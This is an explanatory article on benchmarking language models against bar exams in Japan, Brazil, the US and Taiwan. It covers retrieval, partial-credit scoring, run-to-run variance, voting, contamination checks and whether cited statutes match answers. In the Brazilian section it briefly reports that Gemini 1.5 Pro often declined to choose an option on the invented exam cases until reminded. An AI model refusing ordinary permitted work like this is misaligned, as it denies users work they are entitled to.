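Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.6% on LawQA-JP without retrieval, higher than the 82.1% Shin's finished system scored with retrieval. Even a perfect search could add at most 11 points to Claude's score. As closed-book scores rise, this possible gain shrinks, and the share of it that retrieval achieves becomes a less reliable measure.

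### COLIEE tests the two steps separately

Shin's 511 statements come from COLIEE, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment, which has run every year since 2014. Two of its tasks use statements from the Japanese bar exam. In Task 4, each team receives the relevant Civil Code articles, and its system only has to decide whether they support the statement. This amounts to the gold condition. In Task 3, the system has to find the relevant articles among the 725 in the collection and answer yes or no. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) describes the previous year's Task 3 as covering only retrieval.

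In 2026, the winner of Task 4 judged 79 of 82 statements correctly (96.3%), and the winner of Task 3, which had to find the articles itself, judged 78 of 82 correctly (95.1%). With only 82 statements, a difference of one or two correct answers means very little. Both tasks allowed only open models released before 15 July 2025, so these results don't show the limits of current AI.

The winner of Task 3 solved the search problem by returning a lot of text. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, used dense search to pick 20 articles for each statement, and these included every gold article. Their F2 score for the articles was only 0.22, however. F2 combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives recall more weight:

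F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

With *R* = 1, an F2 score of 0.22 implies a precision of about 5%, meaning that roughly one in 20 retrieved articles was relevant. The runner-up also had perfect recall, but its F2 of 0.78 implies a precision of about 41%. It answered 74 statements correctly. A lawyer checking the system's work might well prefer the runner-up because they would have far fewer irrelevant articles to read.

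Ngo and colleagues' winning run reranked the articles to put the most relevant first and used the language model Qwen3-235B to answer. Their other two runs, which got only 73 right, had no reranking step and used DeepSeek-R1. They credit the win to reranking, but the comparison can't separate its effect from the model's.

The choice of model can matter that much. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes a Task 3 entry that used a BM25 search matching pairs of Japanese characters. Its three runs had a recall of 0.94 to 0.98, but the best score was 65 of 82. After the competition, the team kept the retrieved articles, switched to a newer model and had it work through the issue, the rule and its application, and the score rose to 75.

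Alshehri and colleagues' results also suggest that irrelevant articles reduce accuracy. A vote among nine combinations of models and prompts got 77 of 82 questions right in Task 4, where the organisers supplied only relevant articles. The same vote got 71 right in Task 3, and they say distracting articles confused the weaker models. Retrieval can therefore lower accuracy considerably even when it finds nearly all the relevant articles.

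The remaining difficulty in Task 4 is reading the law closely. Given the right articles, the nine combinations each scored between 80% and 85% on 258 older statements. Shin's model scored about the same on the Civil Code, so one error in five or six seems typical of a single open model on this kind of statement. Voting raised the score to 92% without any extra law, because different model families made different mistakes.

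The winning system's three errors in 2026 all involved small words. In two of them, most of the models treated an exception beginning *tadashi* ("provided that") as cancelling the main rule. In the third, none of the nine models detected that one text had "all" where the other had "any".

Negation, which the Brazilian word counts could not handle, is also still a problem. For 56% of the statements that Qwen3-235B got wrong, its written reasoning did not mention a negation in the article. This figure is only a rough indication because the researchers searched for keywords, and a model can take account of a "not" without writing about it.

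### More reasoning or another look at the article

If most of the remaining errors come from applying the law, showing the model the law again should help little. Shin tested this by showing the model the official text of every article its draft answer cited and having it reconsider the answer. The model changed 173 of 1,232 answers. Of these, 38 went from wrong to right, 44 went from right to wrong, and the other 91 were presumably wrong both times.

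A net loss of six answers could be due to chance, but the re-check showed no sign of a benefit. When the model answered each paper four times and the most common answer counted, the re-check left the 2026 score at 126 and lowered the 2024 score from 108 to 102. According to Shin, 91–96% of the citations were already valid, so there were few to correct and the step mainly led the model to second-guess its answers. Checking had helped in the January experiment with GPT-4.1, but some of that improvement probably came from correcting answers in the wrong format.

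Longer reasoning was more useful, at least on single statements. It raised the model's MCC on 400 JBE-QA statements from 0.606 to 0.710. The retrieved legal text was the same, so the improvement must have come from how the model used it. On full exam questions, however, the model spent so long on the multi-statement questions that 27% of its answers were cut off, and its score on the 2026 paper dropped from 88 to 58.

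### The puzzle of constitutional law

Shin's system earned only 49% of the points in constitutional law, compared with 87% in civil law and 80% in criminal law. On the 2026 paper, it got 22 of the 50 constitutional points, just above the subject minimum of 20. Most of the other models in the study were also weakest in constitutional law. Yet Cao and colleagues found that the constitutional statements in JBE-QA were generally easier than the civil or criminal ones.

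Both findings can be true. JBE-QA was a closed-book test, while Shin's system used a search that covers statutes much better than case law. Retrieval could have raised civil law scores from below constitutional law scores to well above them, without the model getting any worse at constitutional questions.

The exam format may also contribute. On questions with three statements and an option for every combination, a model that judges each statement correctly 79% of the time would answer 49% of questions correctly (0.79³) if its errors were independent. That happens to equal Shin's constitutional score, although the real papers mix formats and sometimes give partial credit. The civil-law score could be higher partly because misjudging one statement is less likely to lead to a wrong answer when a question asks for a pair of statements.

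Running the three conditions separately for each subject would help to show why the constitutional score is near 49%. If the cause is retrieval, the score should rise sharply once the model has the relevant precedents. If the score stays about the same, the cause is the reasoning or the format, and having the model judge the same statements one at a time would show which. The experiment still lacks a set of gold authorities that includes court decisions, because COLIEE's gold articles cover only the Civil Code.

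## Scoring a full exam paper and comparing it with human candidates

Examiners pass or fail a whole paper, and the share of questions a system gets right does not always determine whether it passes. In Brazil it does, because each of the 80 questions earns one point and 40 points pass. Japan's examiners give questions different weights, award partial marks and require a minimum score in every subject, so a researcher who skips any of these steps can get the result wrong.

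### From answers to points

Japan's exam paper has 77 questions worth 175 points. Some require a separate answer for each of several statements and allow partial credit. Shin gives the rule in the January paper on GPT-4.1. If a question worth *n* points has three or more parts, a candidate scores *n* with no errors, *n* − 2 with one error, and 0 with two or more. A candidate can therefore score 4, 2 or 0 on a five-part question worth four points, and getting three of the five parts right earns nothing.

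Part marks soften the penalty for combining statements. A model that judges 90% of statements correctly, with independent errors, gets all five right 59% of the time and makes exactly one error 33% of the time. Its average on a four-point question is

0.59 × 4 + 0.33 × 2 ≈ 3.0 points.

The model averages 75% of the marks, although it gets only 59% of such questions fully right. At 80% accuracy per statement, it would average 53%.

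In Shin's experiment, too, accuracy differed from the share of points earned. The best version of GPT-4.1 got only 49% of the 2024 questions entirely right, which alone would have suggested a fail, but it averaged 94.7 points (54%), above the pass mark of 93.

A marking program has to find the answer in what the model wrote before it can count points. The program in Shin's October tests took the digits after the last "answer" label and gave zero for anything else. For some questions on the 2026 paper, it also had to accept the digits in any order, as the official rules do.

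Leaving out part of an exam can make it impossible to compare models' scores directly with those of human candidates, as happened in *TW-LegalBench* (2026). It covers Taiwan's bar exam and its exam for judges and prosecutors, but not the Chinese essay that both include. The two exams share their questions but weight the subjects differently, so the same answers can produce two different totals.

### Beating the total and failing the exam

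Besides reaching the overall pass mark, a Japanese candidate needs at least 40% of the points in each subject: 20 in constitutional law, 30 in civil law and 20 in criminal law. These minimums stay the same from year to year, but the bar examination committee sets the pass mark after the exam. In 2026 it set the mark at 99 on 5 August, and the Ministry of Justice (法務省) published the results the next day.

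Many candidates fall below the minimum score in a subject. In 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice (法務省), 586 of the 3,815 candidates whose papers counted (15%) fell below the minimum in constitutional law. In 2026, 315 of 3,822 (8%) did.

AI systems can also fail on subject minimums. Shin ran XLaw-JP-27B four times on the 2025 paper, and the totals ranged from 98 to 113, above that year's pass mark of 81. But two of the four runs failed because they scored only 18 and 19 in constitutional law. Qwen3-Swallow 32B, a Japanese-specialised open model, scored 85 on the same paper and also failed on a subject minimum. Anyone claiming that a system passed the Japanese paper therefore needs to report its three subject scores as well as its total.

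### Results on recent papers

The table compares Shin's results with the official figures for human candidates, which Japan's Ministry of Justice (法務省) publishes each August. An asterisk marks a fail. "Successful" candidates are those who passed the multiple-choice stage, which is only part of the exam.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 93 | 81 | 99 |
| Average candidate | 112.1 | 102.1 | 118.1 |
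| Average successful candidate | 120.3 | 110.6 | 126.2 |
| Best candidate | 166 | 167 | 167 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 173 | not run | 171 |
| XLaw-JP-27B, vote of four runs | 129 | 120 | 130 |
| XLaw-JP-27B, average single run | 115.0 | 105.0 | 115.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, one run | 90* | 87 | 101 |
| LLM-jp-4.1 33B, one run | 100 | 88 | 92* |
| Qwen3-Swallow 32B, one run | 96 | 85* | 82* |

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human candidate by seven points in 2024 and by four in 2026. Shin does not explicitly state whether Opus could look up the law during the exam. Shin gave all the open models the same retrieval and labels Opus's score on another test, LawQA-JP, as made without it. The exam scores have no such label, which suggests that Opus did have retrieval there.

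XLaw-JP-27B is a much smaller system that runs on a single 48 GB graphics processor. With voting, it scored above the average successful candidate in all three years. Its lowest score, 120 in 2025, was arguably its best result because the paper was hard. It beat the average candidate by 17.9 points that year, compared with 16.9 in 2024 and 11.9 in 2026. Raw scores from different years are therefore a poor guide to progress unless the human average is reported with them.

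A commercial product reached a similar level to Opus a year earlier. *法律特化 AI『Legal Brain』が “人間超え”* (2025), a press release from the Japanese legal-services company 弁護士ドットコム, reports that its Legal Brain system scored 169 points on the 2025 paper, two more than the best candidate. Legal Brain searches a database of about 2,400 specialist books and 300,000 court decisions. Candidates have no such library in the exam room, so the score is best read as a measure of the model and the library together.

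General-purpose models improved quickly over the same period. Shin cites a 2025 press release from another Japanese company, Legalscape, which reported that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 115 to 118 points on the 2024 paper, close to the human average. Less than a year and a half later, Opus 5.5 scored 173 on the same paper.

American scores are just as high, but they come from a pool of questions rather than one complete paper. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested models on 608 MBE questions without retrieval. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 95.9% right, Claude Opus 4.8 94.7% and GPT-5.4 93.6%. Even Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, got 88.8%. These are raw accuracies, and the MBE counts for only half the total in states that use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), so they don't directly show whether a model would pass.

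### Ten Brazilian papers

The Brazilian results are older but cover more papers. Caparroz and colleagues gave 14 models ten OAB papers, from June 2021 to July 2024, and ran the tests in the last three months of 2024. They submitted questions one at a time and counted the first answer. When a model declined to choose, they reminded it that a candidate has to pick an option. Gemini 1.5 Pro often needed this reminder, probably because it treated the invented cases as real legal problems.

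| Model | Average out of 80 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.6 | 63 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 62 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.1 | 58 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59.3 | 49 | 66 |
| Sabiá-3 | 58.9 | 37 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7 | 34 | 51 |

Of the 140 results, 137 reached the pass mark of 40. The paper's text mentions only two failures, by GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 37th exam and by Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, on the 32nd. Its table of scores also shows Reka Core failing the 34th exam with a score of 37, and it lists GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure under the 38th exam, not the 37th.

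LegalScore itself is an index built from these results. For each paper, the researchers converted every model's percentage *X* into a Z-score,

*Z* = (*X* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the average of the 14 models and *σ* their standard deviation. They added up each model's ten Z-scores and stretched the totals so that the best model got 10 and the worst got 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 10, GPT-4o 9.53 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.

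GPT-3.5 Turbo scored zero on the index even though it passed nine of the ten papers, because the index measures only where a model stands among the models in the comparison. The researchers recalculate it when they add new models. If they added one much stronger model, every other score above zero would fall without any change in the answers. The raw counts are far more useful for judging whether a system could pass the bar exam.

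### How much of a score is luck

Two kinds of chance affect a score. One comes from the choice of questions, since another equally hard paper might have suited the system better or worse. For *n* questions worth one point each and a true accuracy *p*, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

On an 80-question paper with *p* near 50%, this margin of error is 11 percentage points, or about nine questions. A system that scores 44 could have an underlying level anywhere from 35 to 53, so one narrow pass in Brazil is weak evidence that it would pass the next paper.

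GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the ten papers varied about as much as chance alone would produce. They ranged from 34 to 51, with a standard deviation of 4.8 questions, compared with about 4.5 expected from chance. Its one failure can therefore be explained without assuming a hard paper or a weak subject. Its average of 43.7 across all ten papers has a margin of error of only about three questions, which is good evidence that it was slightly better than the pass mark requires.

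The other kind of chance comes from the model. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same system can give different answers to the same paper. Shin ran several systems four times each with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices), and the highest and lowest scores for a system typically differed by 10 to 16 points. Gemma missed the 2024 pass mark by three points and cleared the 2026 mark by two. One run on each paper can't establish that Gemma would usually fail the first and pass the second.

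Even four runs give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. XLaw-JP-27B failed two of its four runs on the 2025 paper, so its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

The settings for this random choice can affect scores as much as access to the law. When Shin had XLaw's base model, Qwen3.8-27B, always take the most likely next word, it often fell into repetitive loops and reached the limit on answer length. It scored 60 on the 2024 paper and 65 on the 2026 paper without legal texts. The developer's recommended settings, together with a higher length limit, raised the scores to 79 and 88. Adding retrieval raised them by roughly the same amount again.

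To compare two systems on the same exam paper, Shin used a paired bootstrap. A program draws 77 questions at random from the paper, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two systems' scores on those questions. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Pairing helps because the effect of a question that is hard for both systems cancels out.

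Even so, a single paper is rarely enough to distinguish similar systems. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to earlier papers raised its 2026 score by 12 points, but the range was −1 to +26. On the 2024 paper the gain was 6 points, with a range of −8 to +22. The same fine-tuning gave a small but clear gain on 3,460 separate true/false statements, so the improvement is probably real and one exam paper was too short to show it.

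The choice of which run to report also matters. The introduction to Shin's January paper gives the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 a score of 96, the highest of three runs. The average was 94.7 and the lowest 94, so all three runs passed the mark of 93. Before the model checked its answers, the runs scored from 91 to 93, so reporting only the best one would have shown a pass even though the average was a fail.

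### Voting over several runs

If a model's errors vary from run to run, its most common answer may be better than a typical single answer. XLaw-JP-27B uses the most common answer from four runs and breaks ties by choosing the tied answer that came from the earliest run.

If a model gets a five-option question right 60% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four options, the vote is right about 79% of the time, because the wrong answers seldom agree. Voting helps even when the model is usually wrong, provided the errors are scattered, as careless slips tend to be. In that case it raises a 40% chance of being right to 51%. But if every error falls on the same tempting option, as can happen when the model misunderstands something, voting lowers a 40% chance to 35%.

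Shin's results follow this pattern. With an earlier version of the search, the base model's four runs on the 2026 paper all gave the same answer on only 26 of the 77 questions. The runs averaged 103.8, and the vote scored 126. With a better search, the runs agreed on 35 questions and averaged 108.3, but the vote scored only 118. On the 2024 paper, the better search scored higher on both measures. A researcher who compared only the voted scores on the 2026 paper would have picked the worse search.

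Voting raised XLaw-JP-27B's score 14 to 15 points above its average run in each of the three years. It also raised the 2025 constitutional score to 26, which is a pass, while single runs passed only about half the time. The four runs cost about $2.60 per paper, so there is little practical reason not to vote.

Shin describes XLaw-JP-27B as the only open system tested to pass in all three years, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Its three passes come from voting, while the rival systems had one run each and might have passed more papers with voting. Two of XLaw-JP-27B's single runs failed in 2025. Its single runs still had the highest average on every paper, so its lead is real even if voting partly explains the three passes.

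The same problem affects comparisons with people. Each candidate sits the paper once, so the official score distribution from 法務省 includes people who had a bad day. A single run of a model is also subject to luck, but voting removes much of that luck from the model's score and none from the candidates' scores. On the 2026 paper, the average single run scored 115.8, which would have beaten about 41% of candidates. The voted score of 130 would have beaten about 66%.

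The voted score is the relevant one for deciding whether to use the system, since the system would run with voting. A comparison with a typical candidate calls for single-run scores. Alternatively, the voted score could be compared with the score from the most common answers of four candidates, which nobody seems to have tried.

### Could the models have seen the papers?

Training a model on past papers is as acceptable as human candidates practising on them. Contamination is a problem only when the test includes questions the model was trained on, because the model may then be recalling a letter from the answer key. No available check can rule this out completely.

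The simplest test is to look for the questions in known training material. Zheng and colleagues note, for example, that the old MBE questions in Bar Exam QA are in MMLU's training file. Finding questions there shows that a model could easily have learned the answers, but not that a particular model did, or that it would have failed otherwise. Chen and colleagues' 608 questions also came from NCBE, so some may be in the same file, and scores around 95% may include some recall.

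Another method is to keep some questions private, as Zheng and colleagues did with the Barbri questions. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, memorisation could explain it, but the Barbri questions are also in a more modern style and could be harder. A small difference would be reassuring, but the workbook has been on sale since 2013 and someone may have put a copy online.

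The third approach uses the age of the papers. If a model has memorised exam papers, it should do best on those that have been public longest. Shin tested Qwen3.8-27B on seven Japanese papers with no legal texts. The human averages in the table help to allow for differences in difficulty. Those for 2019 to 2024 come from *令和６年司法試験短答式試験の結果を受けて* (2024), a summary of the official results by the exam-preparation school LEC, and the 2026 average comes from 法務省. (The 2020 score for the model follows from the five-year average that Shin reports.)

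| Year | Model, closed-book | Average candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 94 | 119.3 | −25 |
| 2020 | 79 | 109.1 | −30 |
| 2021 | 89 | 117.3 | −28 |
| 2022 | 86 | 115.7 | −30 |
| 2023 | 69 | 118.3 | −49 |
| 2024 | 79 | 112.1 | −33 |
| 2026 | 88 | 118.1 | −30 |

The model scored about 33 points below the average candidate on the five oldest papers and 30 points below on the newest. It showed no sign of doing better on old papers, even after allowing for difficulty.

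This is decent evidence against large-scale memorisation, but each score comes from one run, and chance could easily hide an advantage of ten points. The test also can't detect memorisation if a model has seen all the papers equally. Shin accepts that even the newest paper could be in Qwen3.8-27B's training data, because the 2026 exam took place before the model's release and the training data is secret.

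The best evidence would come from a paper that candidates sat after a model's training ended, because the model cannot have seen it. The model could still benefit from older questions on the same points, as human candidates do. Models trained later may have seen the paper, so testing them this way requires a newer one.

Opus 5.5's scores don't clearly show whether it relied on memorised answers. It scored only two points lower on the 2026 paper, which had been public for just a few months, than on the 2024 paper. This small drop suggests that it did not rely heavily on memorised answers. But the 2026 paper was also easier for people, who scored six points higher on it on average, and Opus 5.5 was so close to full marks that it had little room to show an advantage on either paper.

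In Brazil, Caparroz and colleagues single out Sabiá-3 as probably trained for the OAB exam. It passed nine papers comfortably but scored only 37 on the 32nd exam, the oldest in the set, where memorisation should have helped most if the training data went back that far. GPT-4o scored 69 on the newest paper, above its average of 66.4, so its results don't suggest much dependence on old papers either.

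Researchers can contaminate a test themselves by fine-tuning a model on it. Shin trained XLaw-JP-27B on its own answers to the 2019 to 2023 exam papers and kept the 2024 to 2026 papers out of the training data. JBE-QA includes statements from the training years, so Shin does not treat it as an uncontaminated test of the system.

Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at the information company Thomson Reuters, avoid the problem by writing private tests. They add that public tests also become less useful over time, because once the leading models all score near the top, small differences between them mean little. However, nobody outside the company can check the questions or marking of a private test.

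### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

The best-known comparison with human candidates dates from March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated UBE, which combines the MBE with written work. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of candidates. GPT-3.5, the earlier model, had scored near the 10th.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez questioned the group of candidates used to calculate GPT-4's percentile more than the score itself. The 90th-percentile figure fits data from February sittings in Illinois. Most American candidates take the exam in July, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. Repeat takers tend to score lower, so the same score ranks higher in February.

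Martínez then estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's estimated percentile |
|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th |
| July candidates | below 69th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th |

GPT-4 passed comfortably on any of these comparisons, but its score never justified the claim that it was "better than nine lawyers in ten". Martínez estimated that it scored near the middle of the people who went on to qualify. These estimates are approximate because Martínez relied on published summaries and statistical assumptions about how the scores of first-time and successful candidates are distributed.

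The original figure is still in use despite the correction. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (July 2026), a paper about an American exam for nuclear reactor operators, still puts frontier models "near the 90th percentile" on the bar exam and names no comparison group. The paper scores its own model more strictly, marking each of 14 sittings separately against a fixed pass mark, with no rounding up. This method doesn't show how the model ranks against people, but it avoids the need to choose a comparison group.

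Japan's official statistics show the effect of the group without any estimation. In 2026, 法務省 counted 1,305 candidates with at least 130 points among those who met every subject minimum. XLaw-JP-27B's voted score of 130 therefore beat:

- about 66% of all 3,822 candidates
- 62% of the 3,398 who met every subject minimum
- 57% of the 3,068 who passed the multiple-choice stage.

The percentile would presumably fall further among candidates who also passed the written exam. The differences are smaller than in GPT-4's case because most Japanese candidates pass the multiple-choice stage, so removing those who failed changes the group less.

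Percentiles also exaggerate chance differences in score in the middle of the range, where candidates are most tightly packed. About 680 people scored between 120 and 129 in 2026, so a ten-point difference between two runs of the same system could move it by 18 percentile points. Opus 5.5 scored 171, higher than every candidate who sat the 2026 paper, so its percentile is the same whichever group of them it is compared with.

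## Scoring the cited law together with the answer

A bar exam score counts correct options, regardless of the reasoning behind them. A model can choose the correct option by ruling out those that contradict the facts, by guessing, or by recalling the answer key. It can also apply the right rule but cite the wrong article number, so anyone who looks up the article will find a different rule.

The early Brazilian program had less room for this problem, because it reached every option through an article, and eight of its ten right answers came with the right one. A language model's citation has no such fixed link to its answer. The obvious remedy is to mark both and sort each response into one of four cells:

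| | Cites the gold authority | Does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | Joint success | Right answer, law wrong or missing |
| Wrong option | Right law, wrong answer | Neither |

The top row adds up to answer accuracy, and the left column adds up to the authority rate. These two totals don't determine the rate of joint success. If accuracy is 70% and the authority rate is 50%, joint success could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

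### Matching article numbers

To fill in the cells automatically, a program has to find the citations in a free-text response and compare them with the gold authority. Liao's program extracts the name of the code, the article number, and any paragraph or item. If a response names a code once and then lists several articles, the program carries the name forward. It also follows three rules:

- When the gold authority is a whole article, a citation of one of its paragraphs counts as a hit.
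- An article with a suffix is a separate article, so 1101 and 1101-1 never count as each other.
- The whole number has to match, so article 271 earns no credit for article 27.

It helps to convert all citations to one standard form first. *GreekBarRetrieval* does this by joining the source and the article into a single identifier and dropping repeats. For the Brazilian ethics questions, the identifier would also need to include the date of the Code.

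A match shows only that the number appears in the response. Under these rules, a response that mentioned the gold authority only to reject it would presumably still count as a hit. A model can also cite the right provision for a bad reason. In an Indian example from *PROSLEX* (2026), GPT-4 correctly predicted that the Penal Code's section on rioting applied, but the passage it gave as its reason only described a fight. The passage an expert had marked described the appellant leading a group that assaulted and threatened hospital staff, which does meet the legal definition of rioting.

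### Four models on 238 Taiwanese questions

In August 2026, Liao applied the four-cell score to 118 civil-law and 120 criminal-law questions from Taiwan's bar exam, using the gold provisions from the two solution manuals. Four models answered each question five times: Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6 Flash. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not ask for citations. The models cited statutes anyway, with article numbers in 71% to 96% of their civil-law responses. (They did the same on 30 questions from mainland China, in at least 98.9% of responses.)

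In criminal law, 24.0% to 42.4% of responses, depending on the model, chose the right option without citing the gold authority. Another 15.2% to 21.7% cited it and chose a wrong option. In civil law the ranges were 32.7% to 63.1% and 2.7% to 12.1%. Gemma had the most right answers without the gold authority in both subjects. Its full civil-law results were:

| Gemma, civil law | Gold authority cited | Not cited | Total |
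|---|---|---|---|
| Right option | 8.2% | 63.1% | 71.3% |
| Wrong option | 2.7% | 26.0% | 28.7% |
| Total | 10.9% | 89.1% | 100% |

An ordinary benchmark, which scores only the answer, would report 71.3%. Just 8.2% of the responses both gave the right answer and cited the gold authority, so nearly nine in ten right answers did not cite it.

If right answers and right citations were unrelated, joint success would equal accuracy multiplied by the authority rate. For Gemma in civil law, that gives 71.3% × 10.9% ≈ 7.8%, close to the observed 8.2%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

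| Model and subject | Accuracy | Authority rate | Product | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, civil | 71.3% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama, civil | 42.5% | 7.6% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, civil | 37.1% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen, civil | 74.7% | 53.2% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| Gemma, criminal | 64.0% | 36.8% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| Llama, criminal | 46.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, criminal | 44.5% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
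| Qwen, criminal | 68.8% | 65.8% | 45.3% | 44.8% |

The joint success rate is always within two percentage points of the product of the two separate rates. So for any one of these models, a right answer is almost no indication that the response also cites the governing law. The civil-law results for GPT-4o-mini are slightly less clear, because its right answers cited the gold authority about twice as often as its wrong ones (12% against 6%). Llama showed the reverse pattern, and with only 118 questions, both differences could be due to chance.

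Near-independence doesn't prove that knowing the article was irrelevant to the answers. Suppose half the questions in a set are easy but depend on obscure articles, and the other half are hard but depend on famous ones. On the easy half, a model gets 80% right and cites the gold authority for 20%, always alongside a right answer. On the hard half, it gets 40% right and cites the gold authority for 80%, including every question it gets right. Within each half, right answers and right citations overlap as much as those rates allow. Over the whole set, accuracy is 60%, the authority rate is 50% and joint success is 30%, exactly the product of the other two rates.

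One of Liao's side experiments suggests that knowing the governing article did affect whether a model cited it. Each model saw the facts of a question without the options and had to name up to three governing provisions. Qwen named the gold authority for 50 of the 118 civil-law questions. In the main test, 23% of its right answers to those 50 questions lacked the gold authority, compared with 64% of its right answers to the rest.

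Comparing different models also gives quite a different result from comparing one model's answers across questions. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 German practice cases. Models whose citations overlapped more with the reference solutions also tended to write better essays, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Some of that correlation may come from the marking, since the AI judges compared each essay with the same reference solution. The finding is consistent with the Taiwanese results, where Qwen had both the highest accuracy and the highest authority rate. A model that is better at law can do better on both measures even if the questions it answers correctly are not the ones where it cites the right law.

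### What the responses cited instead

Of Gemma's right civil-law answers, 63.1% did not cite the gold authority. This includes 22.1% that cited nothing and 41.0% that cited only other provisions. The second group is more worrying for a user because those responses look properly supported. They cited an average of 2.27 provisions each, almost the same as the 2.34 in responses that included the gold authority.

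The authority rate is also generous because only one of several citations has to match the gold authority. Qwen's joint success in civil law falls from 41.1% to 3.7% if the gold authority must be the only citation. That requirement is surely too strict, because many legal answers need more than one article. But a reader who gets four articles with no indication of which one matters still has to work that out.

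Question 42 of the 2022 civil-law paper is a good example of right answers with the wrong law. Its gold authority is article 1146 of the Civil Code, on claims to recover an inheritance. Gemma chose the right option in all five runs and never cited article 1146:

| Run | Articles cited |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1101, 1122, 1123 |
| 2 | 1103, 1129, 1130 |
| 3 | 1101-1, 1129, 1212 |
| 4 | 1101, 1109, 1123 |
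| 5 | 1129-1, 101, 1122 |

Thirteen of the 15 citations are to articles between 1101 and 1130. These articles are numerically close to 1146, but they belong to the Code's part on family law, and the part on inheritance starts at article 1138. The citations also changed from run to run while the answer stayed the same, so it seems unlikely that the answer depended on them.

### Permission not to cite

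Liao then added one sentence to the civil-law prompt, allowing the model to reason without naming an article if it was unsure of the number.

| Model | Responses with article numbers, original prompt | With the extra sentence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 70.7% | 5.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama | 79.5% | 5.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.7% | 4.9% | +0.9 |
| Qwen | 96.4% | 57.3% | −2.3 |

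In three models, the article numbers nearly disappeared and accuracy changed by less than a point. Those models could evidently reach their answers without writing down an article number. Most of their responses still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". Qwen kept more of its citations, and it was also much better than the other three at naming the right provision from the facts alone.

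GPT-4o-mini's numbers seem to have been the shakiest. When Liao asked it to recite the gold provisions in civil law, it admitted uncertainty about every one, though it had put article numbers in 90% of its responses. (Reciting an article word for word is harder than knowing what it covers, so this overstates the contradiction somewhat.)

The extra sentence is easy to add and worth using because many of the citations it removes would have been wrong, but it can't supply the right ones. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test built from American legal material, similarly reports that telling models they may abstain reduced confident fabrication in some models but did not make their citations more accurate.

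Asking a model for its reasoning can change its answers. Llama got 68.8% of the criminal-law questions right when prompted only for a letter, but 46.0% when it had to reason first. Gemma's accuracy fell by 4.7 points with reasoning, and the other two models' accuracy stayed the same. A joint score therefore describes the model under the reasoning prompt, and is best reported with the accuracy from a letter-only prompt.

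### How much of the mismatch is real

Articles other than Liao's gold authority may also support the correct option. If every provision that Gemma cited in a right civil-law answer were acceptable, its joint success would rise from 8.2% to at most 49.2%, still far below its accuracy of 71.3%. Qwen's would rise from 41.1% to at most 73.2%, which is almost all of its right answers. Alternative articles could therefore explain nearly all of Qwen's mismatches, but they would leave a large gap for Gemma unless right answers that cite no provision also counted as successes. A lawyer could narrow down the actual effect by reading 50 or 100 of the responses.

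This objection doesn't apply to responses that cited the gold authority but chose a wrong option, because accepting an alternative article wouldn't make those answers right. About one criminal-law response in five was of this kind. These responses look like the errors that remained in earlier experiments when researchers gave models the right law.

Multiple choice also allows a model to eliminate options without recalling the rule. Liao accepts that this may make the mismatch larger than it would be on open questions. Human candidates also eliminate options, and they don't have to cite article numbers on a multiple-choice paper, so it would be unfair to fail a model for this when ranking it against them. But a joint score should expose elimination, among other things, when it is used to judge whether the model's explanations are safe to rely on.

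The gap can be small on open questions. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) gave models Greek bar questions together with whole chapters of the relevant codes. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on its facts, its cited articles and its analysis. The models did worst on cited articles, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 8.7 on facts, 8.2 on cited articles and 8.4 on analysis. The small gap may be only partly due to the open format, because the models also had the text of the law.

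The weakest point of the Taiwanese study is its choice of models. None of the four was a leading model in August 2026, and GPT-4o-mini's 37% in civil law is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Tests of stronger models have found gaps too:

- *TW-LegalBench* had models supply the applicable provisions for 535 Taiwanese criminal cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had answered 83% of multiple-choice questions on criminal law correctly, but its statute accuracy on the cases was 5.7%. The paper puts 24.1% down to provisions that do not exist and 70.2% to real provisions that did not apply. The program extracted citations down to the level of paragraph and item, so some of these errors may be near misses.
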